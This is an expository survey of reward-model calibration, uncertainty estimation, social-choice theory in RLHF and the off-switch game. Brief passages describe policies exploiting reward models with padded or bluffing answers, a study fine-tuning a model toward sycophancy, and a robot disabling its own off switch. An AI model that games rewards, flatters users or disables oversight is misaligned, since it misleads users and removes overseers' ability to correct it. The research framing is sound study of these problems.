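Suppose a reward model gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred in every comparison. If the order of the two answers is random, the first one wins half the time, so the ECE is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to choose between two answers.

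Real reward models can become better calibrated while becoming less accurate. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, before training on it. The ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the noise pushed the probabilities towards 50%, offsetting the model's overconfidence. Models trained on the noisy labels kept 93–95% of their best accuracy. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have concluded that corrupting the labels improves a reward model.

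The 50% model lacks *refinement*, which is how well predictions separate cases that turn out differently. The Brier score measures calibration and refinement together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If a model states p in a group of cases where the event happens with frequency q, its average score there is

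$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right penalizes miscalibration. The second is smallest when q is close to 0 or 1, which means the model has separated the cases well.

A model that always gives 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. A second model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 90%, and is right 90% of the time, scores 0.09. A third gives its preferred answer 99%, is also right 90% of the time, and scores 0.098. The third model has an ECE of 0.09, but its Brier score is still far better than that of the 50% model, which is perfectly calibrated. Ranking them this way is reasonable if the model's job is to pick answers, but less so if someone skips human review whenever the stated probability passes 95%.

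The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so the best p in the formula above is always q. Some plausible measures, such as average absolute error, lack this property. Under that measure, a forecaster who believes an outcome is 70% likely does best by reporting 100%. Developers train most reward models with a logarithmic penalty, which is also proper, so training encourages calibration on the training data. But a model that has partly memorised those data can still be far too confident on new comparisons.

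ECE is also easy to reduce after training. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b, to a small set of labelled cases and turns a score gap d into the probability 1/(1 + e^−(ad+b)). With a positive a, this keeps the probabilities in the same order, so it can correct calibration without improving the model's ability to tell cases apart. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore report ECE but choose between methods by the Brier score and the logarithmic penalty.

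Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) give figures for both properties in *WILDREWARD*. They trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations. After they fitted Platt scaling to half of a benchmark, the ECE on the other half was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model. Accuracy was 77% or 78% on the full benchmark, depending on model size, and rose to 87% when they kept only the comparisons with a score gap above 0.2, about half of the total. The second result is more useful for deciding which cases to pass to a human, because it shows that the score gaps separate easier comparisons from harder ones.

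### Two meanings of 70%

A reward model can give a 70% probability that people prefer answer A for two different reasons. It may have data on thousands of similar comparisons, in which 70% of people chose the answer that resembled A. Or it may have so little data that two possibilities fit equally well, one where 95% of people prefer A and one where 45% do, and it gets 70% by averaging them.

Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. For preferences, the plainer words are disagreement and ignorance. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's ignorance, separates them with a standard formula. Let Y be 1 if a person picks A and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for whatever the data leave open:

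$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{ignorance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both situations. All of it is disagreement with thousands of similar comparisons, whereas with the two rival accounts, 0.0625 is ignorance and 0.1475 is disagreement.

More votes on the same comparison reduce only the ignorance. After a few dozen votes, the second system would have good evidence for one of its two accounts, while the first would still be at 70%. So only ignorance is a reason to learn more about what people prefer. Disagreement raises the separate question of what to do when people differ, which more votes don't settle.

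Whether a split in preferences counts as disagreement or ignorance depends on what the system can observe. Suppose experts want short answers and beginners want long ones. The split looks like disagreement if the system can't tell who is asking. If it can ask users about their experience, much of the split becomes ignorance that one question would remove.

An ordinary calibration test can't distinguish the two situations, because most datasets have one vote per comparison, and in both situations that vote goes to A 70% of the time. With ten votes per comparison, the well-informed system's 70% cases would mostly split about seven to three, whereas the other system's would be a mix of nearly unanimous and nearly even ones.

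Some reward models don't separate their own uncertainty from disagreement among annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to spread probability over a scale of ratings. It treats a wide spread as a sign of model uncertainty and separate peaks as a way to represent annotator disagreement. But a model with too little information to decide between two ratings would also produce two peaks, even if annotators agree, so the peaks alone don't show whether more labels would help.

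### Estimating ignorance

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its members should agree on an answer's score if the data determine it, and may differ otherwise. The standard deviation of their scores, u, is used to estimate how uncertain the data leave the score. The plausible rewards for each answer range from r − βu to r + βu, where r is the average score and β is a multiplier the developer sets.

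An ensemble's spread can be a misleading measure of uncertainty, because adding 5 to all of one member's scores widens the spread on every answer without changing any of that member's predictions. *RewardUQ* prevents this with a training penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero.

A *Bayesian linear head* needs only one model. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Instead of settling on one set of weights, the method works out how far the weights could vary and still fit the data:

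$$u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum (z^{+}-z^{-})(z^{+}-z^{-})^{\top}$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ describe the preferred and rejected answers in each training comparison, and λ sets how much the weights can vary before there are any data. Suppose λ is 1 and the only features are length and politeness. The training data contain 99 comparisons, all between answers that differ by one unit in length and are equally polite. H is then 100 for length and 1 for politeness. One unit of length contributes an uncertainty of 0.1, while one unit of politeness contributes 1 because the comparisons provided no information about politeness.

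Neither method detects errors that come from a consistent bias in the data. If raters like answers with dead links, every member of an ensemble learns to score those answers highly, so the members agree.

*RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian linear head, two kinds of ensemble, and dropout, which scores each answer several times with random parts of the network switched off. The researchers trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, using starting models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

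They also needed a way to check the ranges. If A's reward lies between 1 and 3 and B's lies between 0 and 2, A's reward minus B's is between −1 and 3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that people prefer A is then between 27% and 95%. The *expected bound calibration error* groups comparisons by their upper limit and averages the amount by which the observed frequency exceeds it. (Each comparison counts in both orders, so checking the lower limits gives the same result.) Frequencies inside the limits add no error, so a model could score zero error by making every range very wide, but its predictions would be as uninformative as giving every comparison a 50% chance.

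A ranking score makes up for this. It treats a prediction as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap, and calculates

$$\frac{\text{confident and right}}{\text{right}+0.2\times\text{wrong}}-\frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong}+0.2\times\text{right}}$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and 40 of the right predictions and 4 of the wrong ones are confident, it scores 40/84 − 4/36, or about 0.37.

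The study reports detailed calibration results for two starting models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. For both, the ECE was below 0.1 and the bound error was below 0.01. These errors are low partly because the researchers had already excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01.

No method had the best ranking score in every setting. The Bayesian head led in most of them but did worse than an ensemble on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. Methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when developers had already tuned it as a reward model. Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident.

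The researchers deliberately didn't train any policies, so the study doesn't show whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better behaviour. Wen and colleagues found almost no correlation between calibration error and training results, which is a reason to doubt that they do, although the reward models tested were ordinary ones without any estimate of ignorance.

### From pairs to longer rankings

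Reward models often have to pick the best of several answers, and good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good probabilities for that. *Calibrated Preference Learning* gives a counterexample with three items. Suppose all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally common among people, and a model assigns these probabilities:

| Ranking | True frequency | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
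| A, then B, then C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C, then B, then A | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Each of the other four | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The two overrated rankings are the reverse of each other, so their errors cancel on every pair. A beats B half the time, both in the model and in reality, and the same is true of the other two pairs. But B comes first in two of the six rankings, and the model underrates both, so it gives B a 1/6 chance of being best when the true chance is 1/3.

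A reward model with a single score per answer can't produce this exact table, because three equal scores imply six equally likely rankings. The paper shows that the guarantee fails for such models too. In experiments on two real ranking datasets, a method that learned a separate probability for each pair was well calibrated on pairs, but a single set of scores fitted to those probabilities was poorly calibrated.

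In the paper, better-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this link varied by category. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable requirements. The researchers suggest that answers can be more or less safe or relevant, so a model's confidence can track their quality, whereas one small error makes a mathematical answer wrong. Whatever the reason, good overall calibration is weak evidence that a reward model can judge mathematics.

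### Changed data and optimisation

A model that is calibrated on one set of answers may not be calibrated on another. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the test material into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
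|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

They also damaged the answers by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. With light damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. By then, the model was giving close to 50% to everything. Calibration was worst on answers that still resembled the training data. These results come from one small model from 2023, so the pattern is more informative than the figures.

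Training a policy produces answers unfamiliar to the reward model, without anyone damaging the text. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model is fitted to answers from an earlier version of the policy. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to the old answers may fit the new ones poorly, even with unlimited data on the old ones.

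Suppose a reward model gives each answer in a large group a 90% chance of being good. Ordinary answers make up 95% of the group, and 94% of them are good. The other 5% are confident-sounding bluffs, of which only 14% are good. Overall, 90% of the group is good, so the model is calibrated. If training then raises the share of bluffs to half, perhaps because they are easier to write, only 54% of the group is good, but the model still gives each answer a 90% chance.

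The training algorithm can make such errors worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each score is from the group's average. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a padded, repetitive one scores 20 and raises the average of the four answers to 9. The padded answer is then 1.66 standard deviations above the average and the good one 0.15 below it, so GRPO pushes the policy towards the padded answer and slightly away from the good one. The paper proposes giving less weight to answers whose scores are uncertain.

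An ensemble's spread can serve the same purpose. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three existing rules, which use the members' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three members score one answer 2, 2 and 2, and another 1, 3 and 5. The second answer ranks higher by average score (3 to 2), but the first ranks higher by lowest score (2 to 1) and by the average minus half the variance (2 to 1.67). The paper instead recommends a reward model that outputs a whole distribution of rewards, with a formula that derives the training reward from that distribution. All of these methods depend on the spread being wide where the scores are wrong.

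Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration while a policy was training. Their reward model, which their own company built, estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They fitted Platt scaling once, on 1,024 answers from other language models. They then used the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and compared the rewards for all 25,600 of its answers with the answer key. The ECE was 0.074. A second run used a more conventional judge, built on the same language model, that took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions. The ECE in that run was 0.141. The first reward's average stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign of the policy exploiting overconfidence.

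The good calibration didn't carry over to harder material. When training used only problems that the policy mostly failed, the average stated probability of being correct was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. In a separate test on computer code, answers given a probability above 90% were correct 74% of the time.

Halving the calibration error also made no clear difference to the trained policy. It solved 76.8% of test problems after training on the better-calibrated reward and 75.5% after training on the less calibrated one, a gap that could easily be chance. GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and in 57% of the groups the eight answers were either all right or all wrong, so neither reward could help much. The run was also short, at 100 steps, and exploitation might appear later.

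Fine-tuning might also affect a language model's confidence in its own answers, which is separate from the reward model's calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the fine-tuned model's expected calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not find the collapse named in the title.

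Recalibration reduced the ECE to 0.042. A model fine-tuned on ordinary trivia had an ECE of 0.037, and Sahoo interprets the remaining gap as lasting damage. But the original model had a higher ECE, 0.060, after the same correction, so the evidence for damage is weak. The study doesn't show that calibration is safe either, because the training was light and the model tended to correct the planted answers in a check beforehand.

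### Honesty about the evidence

Judging a system by calibration means checking whether its confidence matches its evidence, regardless of the consequences. Overstating confidence by ten percentage points counts the same for a poem as for a drug dose, and it doesn't matter whether the error leads someone to a good decision or a bad one.

The usual view is that caution belongs in the decision and not in the probability, though people who care mainly about consequences may object. Suppose a medical assistant's evidence gives a symptom a 2% chance of being serious, but people will see a doctor only if they hear 10%. Reporting 10% would save lives. However, the assistant can report 2% and still recommend seeing a doctor, because a small chance of death outweighs a wasted afternoon. Inflated figures also mislead anyone who needs them for another purpose, such as a clinic planning its appointments,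 and they stop working once people learn to discount them.

This reply is convincing as long as people pay attention to recommendations. If they predictably don't, a defender of calibration has to accept that honesty will sometimes lead to deaths.

Calibration is also only part of honesty. A doctor who told every patient the town's average risk would be perfectly calibrated while withholding what each patient's test results showed. Under a proper scoring rule, leaving out relevant evidence worsens the expected score.

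### A single case

Calibration is a property of a set of cases, not of any single case, since, as LeVine and colleagues point out, nobody can compute an accuracy from one example. A model can also be calibrated on one set and not on another, even when both contain the same case. *Calibrated Preference Learning* describes a forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain in two weather patterns, although it rains on 20% of days in one and 40% in the other. If the patterns are equally common, the forecast is right on average but wrong for each pattern.

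Prediction intervals have the same limitation. If 90% of a model's intervals contain the true reward, they could contain it for all of the easiest 80% of answers but only half of the hardest 20%. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the right coverage for individual answers as the calibration data grow. But the proof assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and training the policy changes the distribution of its answers.

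An evaluator can check narrower sets, such as medical questions about children, but chance affects the results more when a set is small. In a set of 25 comparisons where the true frequency is 90%, the observed frequency differs from it by about 5 points on average through chance alone. That is about as large as some calibration errors researchers report for whole benchmarks. Rare kinds of questions, where a mistake may matter most, are the hardest to check because there are so few of them.

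## Applying the three criteria when people disagree

Suppose a company has to choose one default answer for 100 users. Sixty prefer answer A by 1 unit of reward, and the other forty prefer answer B by 5 units.

If the true reward is the sum of all the users' rewards, B is better. With B, the forty users who prefer it gain 200 units in total and the other sixty lose 60, so choosing A has a regret of 140. Majority ranking favours A by 60 votes to 40, so a reward model that scores A higher agrees with 60% of the users, the highest agreement possible. A calibrated model gives a 60% chance that a user prefers A, which is correct whichever answer the company chooses.

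The case for B assumes that one unit means the same to every user. The case for A assumes that strength of feeling shouldn't count, or that nobody can compare it between people. The 60% figure requires neither assumption, but the company needs another rule to turn it into a choice.

### Adding up strength of feeling

The best-known argument for summing is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences between gambles obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as do the preferences of whoever judges for society. He also assumes that if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. It follows that an outcome's value to society is a weighted sum of its values to individuals.

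A coin toss shows why. In one gamble, heads gives two users a good answer and tails gives neither of them one. In another, heads gives a good answer only to the first user and tails only to the second. Each user has a 50% chance of a good answer in both gambles, so both users are indifferent, and society must be too. If W is the value to society, then

$$W(\text{both})+W(\text{neither})=W(\text{first only})+W(\text{second only})$$

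This holds only if the total benefit is the sum of the two users' benefits. Someone who thinks the second gamble is worse, because it always leaves one user out, has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

Harsanyi also argued that an impartial person should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. For the 100 users, that person's expected gain is 0.4 × 5 = 2 units from B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units from A.

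The theorem does not specify the weights, and the result can depend on them. If the company rescales everyone's rewards so that the gap between A and B is 1, A wins by 60 to 40. This rescaling still compares people, because it treats everyone as having the same amount at stake.

The standard objection, from Robbins, is that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Harsanyi (2008) replies in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He assumes that the same psychological laws govern everyone's satisfactions, and that people differ because of upbringing, experience and genes. Our comparisons are often wrong because we know those laws poorly, but that doesn't make them meaningless. He concedes that we may be unable to judge some cases,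 such as whether admirers of a very obscure kind of art really enjoy it or only believe they do.

Harsanyi's reply is convincing for large differences. B has the higher total as long as the forty care more than 1.5 times as much, so the company doesn't need to know that they care exactly five times as much. But Harsanyi expects the worst errors when people judge others from very different cultures, as is usual for a chatbot with users all over the world.

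Developers also need a common unit for comparing people's feelings. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected can't provide one, because the same sum means less to a rich rater than to a poor one. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparing utility across people and draws on the idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. The Bradley–Terry model offers something similar if one assumes that people with equally strong feelings make errors at the same rate, since error rates then measure everyone's feelings in the same unit. But under that assumption, a careful rater, who makes fewer errors, seems to care more than a hurried one with the same feelings.

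### Majorities that run in a circle

Majority ranking needs no common unit. With two answers it always gives a result, apart from ties, but with three it may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the classic example, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. One person ranks the options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another.

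In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. With three or more options and at least two people, no method of combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
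- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to summing rewards, because the sum uses strengths of preference. Arrow left these out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Anyone who agrees with him has to give up one of the theorem's conditions, and the last is the most controversial.

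Reward models have the same problem. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three answers where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds preference requires a score gap of 0.69, so adding the gaps around the cycle would put A 2.08 points above itself. The best compromise gives all three answers the same score, and the model then predicts 50% for every pair even though people split 67 to 33.

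They also found that representing the answers in more detail can increase the total error. A reward model that represents two answers identically has to score them equally, which loses information, but one that distinguishes more answers is exposed to more cycles. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### What one reward model does with mixed opinions

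Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single Bradley–Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if the data cover all pairs of answers equally, the fitted model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each one wins against the others. The paper uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was.

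Suppose the company's data include a third answer, C. The sixty rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted model ranks B first, although 60% of users prefer A to B. It is also badly calibrated on this pair, because its score for B is 0.31 higher than its score for A, which implies that only 42% prefer A.

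It chose the answer with the larger total only by luck, since the ranking would be the same if the forty's preference were 0.1 units instead of 5. A different third answer can reverse the order of A and B. If the sixty rank an answer D between A and B, and the forty rank D last, A wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 40%. This order therefore depends on which other answers are in the data, which violates Arrow's last condition.

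Raters can exploit this. If the sixty falsely say that they prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general have an incentive to misreport in this way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons removes this information, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms the few who need it. More data wouldn't help. They prove that even when people choose without error, unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average value. The order is correct if disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer, but it can be wrong when some answers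 are more divisive than others.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda counting may partly explain why some chatbots sound like a safe average, because it favours answers that few people rank low. Mixed opinions may also harm calibration. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that reward models trained on a mixture of preference datasets typically had high calibration errors, which they attributed to extreme scores.

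Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a reward model to give each answer a range of scores, which is wide where people disagree. They trained models on Bai and colleagues' data, in which raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of these prompts after training on the helpfulness data, 4% after training on the harmlessness data, and 25% after training on both. One version of the new model, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, cut the 25% to 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, versus 68% for the ordinary model.

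That is useful when answers are harmful, but the same rule penalises any divisive answer, so it could remove the Pell Grant information more reliably than ordinary training does.

### Several reward functions that match the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep the disagreement instead of averaging it away. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, they train several reward functions, each with a weight. For any two answers, the combined prediction is the total weight of the functions that prefer the first:

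$$\hat p(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A)>r_j(B)\big]$$

Here α_j is the weight of reward function r_j, and the bracketed term is 1 if r_j gives A the higher reward and 0 otherwise. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if this total matches the share of annotators who prefer A. For the 100 users, two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 achieve this. For Condorcet's three voters, three functions with equal weights reproduce every two-thirds majority, which no single reward function can do.

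The method works without recording who the annotators were or sorting them into groups. The first reward function learns from the share of votes each answer received, whereas developers usually keep only the majority's choice. Each later function learns from the error that remains, and the algorithm then readjusts all the weights. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed depends on how much error one accepts, not on the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally intractable even with complete data, so their procedure is a heuristic.

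The tests used four datasets with several ratings per comparison. On average, between 63% and 84% of raters agreed with the majority. Sets of two to four reward functions matched raters' splits on new prompts better than the best possible single reward function, and the gains levelled off at about six functions. The functions also ranked answers differently from one another.

The comparison with a single reward uses a weak baseline. The researchers assumed that the single function always predicts the majority's choice with complete certainty, which gives it a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 on the 60–40 split. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that gave the majority choice a probability of 60% would have no error there. The experiments show that a few reward functions can capture much of the disagreement, but not that they predict it better than one model with good probabilities. One of the four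 datasets also used scores from reward models in place of human ratings. *Calibrated Preference Learning* showed with three items that a set of reward functions can match opinion on every pair and still be wrong about which answer most people rank first.

Besides a probability, the set provides several consistent points of view, each of which can be used to train a separate policy. A developer can show users an answer from each policy, let them choose the policy that suits them, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight.

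### Whether matching opinion is a moral aim

Picking at random has some appeal because it seems fairer. If the same sixty people outvote the same forty on a hundred questions, the forty never get their answer under majority ranking, but they get it about forty times under random selection. In the original example, random selection gives an expected total of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 200 = 116 units, compared with 60 for always choosing A and 200 for always choosing B.

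But reproducing people's preferences can also leave almost everyone worse off. Suppose each of 100 users has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that user and 0 to the rest, and another answer is worth 0.9 to everyone. Following a randomly chosen user's preferences gives an average of 0.01, while the shared answer would give 0.9. Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the worst-case loss under this rule grows in proportion to the number of options.

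A calibrated set of reward functions also reproduces raters' mistakes. Bai and colleagues, for example, found that raters preferred answers with dead links. Halpern and colleagues don't want a chatbot to mirror the population on highly contested questions, because they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They also prove that developers can remove the reward functions furthest from general opinion and still keep the set fairly well calibrated. But a function may be far from general opinion because it reflects the few annotators who know better.

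Matching opinion is therefore best treated as a description of how much people disagree, which a single score does not show. It becomes a reasonable moral aim for matters of taste, or where people have a claim to an equal say. Even then, it reflects only the people the developer asked, who in the college example were mostly from high-income families.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average welfare a developer can lose by seeing only comparisons. They borrow a measure from voting theory called *distortion*:

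$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{average utility of the best policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method produces}}$$

A distortion of 1 means zero relative regret, and a distortion of 2.5 allows up to 60%. Everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, so the measure assumes that utilities can be compared between people. Each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably they pick the better answer. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99.3% if β is 5.

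Welfare is lost because votes don't rise in proportion to the strength of people's preferences. At β = 5, a utility gap of 0.01 raises the chance of picking the better answer from 0.5 to about 0.5125, an increase of 1.25 per unit of utility. A gap of 1 raises it to 0.99, an increase of only 0.49 per unit, so weak preferences count about 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest ones.

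Suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. With β = 5, people's choices between any two answers split almost exactly 50–50. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is A, however many people take part, even though A has a higher average utility (0.20) than the others (0.08).

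Gölz and colleagues prove that no method working from one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival policy, and it does so without fitting a reward. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, even without a KL penalty and with all pairs compared equally often.

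| β | Best possible distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The last column gives the tighter of two bounds, which is Gölz and colleagues' bound for β = 1 and Alipour and Goyal's for the other two values of β. For large β, RLHF's distortion can come close to β.

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse, because people's errors reveal how strongly they feel. In the original case, if 1 unit of reward is 1 unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, the sixty choose A only 73% of the time and the forty almost never choose it. A gets 44% of the votes, so the majority favours B, the answer with the larger total. If everyone is twice as reliable, A gets 53% and wins the majority, even though B still has the larger total.

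With a KL penalty, RLHF can do far worse. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values answer Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while one person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the others at 0. If almost all the comparisons involve Z, the scores of X and Y depend on how often each one beats Z. Both rarely beat it, but the one person in 5,000 who prefers Y is enough to put Y's score above X's. If the original model almost never produces Z, the penalty keeps the policy from moving towards Z, and it learns to give Y instead. The policy's average utility is then 0.0002, whereas giving X would have achieved 0.1.

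This example depends on raters comparing answers very different from those the model normally gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers match. All these bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't show how much welfare users of real chatbots lose.

An average also does not show who bears the loss, so *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies the effects on each participant or group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) went further in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* and let the policy differ between groups. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and measured the distortion for six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under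 their method and 1.28 under Nash learning with one policy for everyone. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-off group did worse under the single learned policy than under random choice. These figures depend on the assumption, which Robbins rejected, that one person's rating of 4 is equal to another's.

If the company can tell its users apart, it can give A to the sixty and B to the forty, for a total of 260 units. No single answer can do as well, and nobody has to compare one user's feelings with another's. However, Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases and polarise them. Personalisation is also impossible when one decision affects everybody, such as how fast self-driving cars should pass a school.

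## Deciding when to defer to a human

A system that is unsure what people want can often ask them. But questions take up people's time, and people sometimes give the wrong answer, so the system has to decide when to defer and when to act alone.

### The off-switch game

The standard model of this decision comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U and the robot doesn't, but the robot wants whatever is best for the human. It has three options:

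- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

In the original story, the robot acts alone by disabling its off switch, but the same model applies to any system that can hand a decision to a person.

Suppose a software assistant is clearing space on a user's computer by deleting old folders. Half of the folders have a backup, and deleting one of these is always worth +10. The other half have no backup. Deleting one of those is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, the chance that it destroys something the user still needs. Leaving a folder alone is worth 0 and corresponds to switching off.

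An assistant that can't tell which folders have backups knows only that 5% of deletions do harm. Deleting without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. If the assistant asks first and the user always answers correctly, it deletes only the harmless 95%, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. Asking therefore gains 5, before counting the user's time.

The general formula follows the same steps. Write E[U; U > 0] for the average of U when every negative value counts as zero. A human who judges correctly allows only actions with a positive value, so waiting is worth E[U; U > 0]. Without waiting, the robot can get the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from waiting is

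$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[U;\,U>0]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U;\,U>0],\ \mathbb{E}[-U;\,U<0]\big\}$$

If the robot would otherwise have acted, the gain from deferring is the expected harm that the human prevents, E[−U; U < 0]. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, the gain is the expected benefit that the human allows, E[U; U > 0]. The gain is always the smaller of these two amounts, because the robot would act without deferring only if it expected more benefit than harm. For the folders, the expected harm is 5 and the expected benefit is 9.5, so the gain is 5.

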